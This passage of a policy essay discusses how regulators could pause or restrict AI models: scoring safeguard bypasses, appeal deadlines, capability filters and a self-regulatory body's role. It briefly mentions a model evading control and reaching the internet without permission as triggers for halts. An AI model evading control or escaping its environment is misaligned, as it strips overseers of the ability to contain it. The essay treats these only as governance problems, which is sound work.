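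If the regulator had to state its evidence, other people could check its estimate of the risk. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for bypasses. It would score how much more a bypass lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how hard the technique is to find. If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure. Companies should not be the ones to decide how serious their own flaws are, but a regulator could adopt a scale like this after public comment and then be required to apply it to every developer.

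A developer also needs somewhere to appeal quickly. The Export Control Reform Act exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from the usual law on judicial review, so a challenger has to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, a company that used Anthropic's models, sued on 23 June to have the order cancelled, according to The Next Web (2026). Lutnick withdrew the order a week later.

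Anthropic's draft bill would go to the opposite extreme and require a court's permission before any halt. If the court took a month, a hosted model could do a great deal of harm in that time, and an open-weight model would be impossible to recall. If the regulator could instead act first and defend its decision within a week, a mistaken pause would cost $350 million on the earlier figures. That is a lot of money, but unlike the release of dangerous weights, it could be remedied, because Congress could compensate the developer when the regulator had acted without reasonable grounds.

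Partial restrictions disrupt less than a full halt, and the government used two kinds in June. The first limited who could use a model. The preview of GPT-5.6 and the partial return of Mythos let some trusted users carry on, but they also let officials decide which companies could have a valuable tool before their competitors. The second kind limits what a model will do. Anthropic's new filter blocks the disputed technique and sends the request to an older model, leaving Fable available for most other work. An order could have required this from the start, perhaps with a cruder filter for the first few days. Limits on capability involve less favouritism, so they should normally come first, but they don't work when the regulator can't tell which capability is dangerous or when the model is evading control.

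### Could an SRO hold the power?

Thomas would have the government supervisor decide whether to suspend a model already in use. This avoids the most obvious problem, a conflict of interest. A board that included Anthropic's competitors would have had a financial interest in keeping Fable offline, and Anthropic would have had reason to distrust even a correct decision. The Fifth Circuit's ruling on the horse-racing authority also makes it legally risky to let a private body act first and have the government review its decision later.

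But Thomas's plan would still give the SRO much of the power. Models would have to pass its safety tests before deployment, so it could keep one off the market by failing it or testing it slowly. A developer could appeal, but its model would stay unreleased in the meantime. A statute would need deadlines for this stage as well, and the supervisor would need the power to take over stalled cases.

A voluntary body such as SAFA could do much less, because it could not bind developers that had not joined and antitrust law limits what its founders can agree among themselves.

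An SRO is better suited to halts that require little judgement, like the stock exchanges' automatic trading halts. AI developers could agree, with the supervisor's approval, to stop a training run or test whenever a model reached the internet without permission. OpenAI says it can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Since the same trigger would apply to every member, none would have to accuse a rival. The supervisor would still have to decide disputed cases like Fable, where the main question was whether the danger was real.
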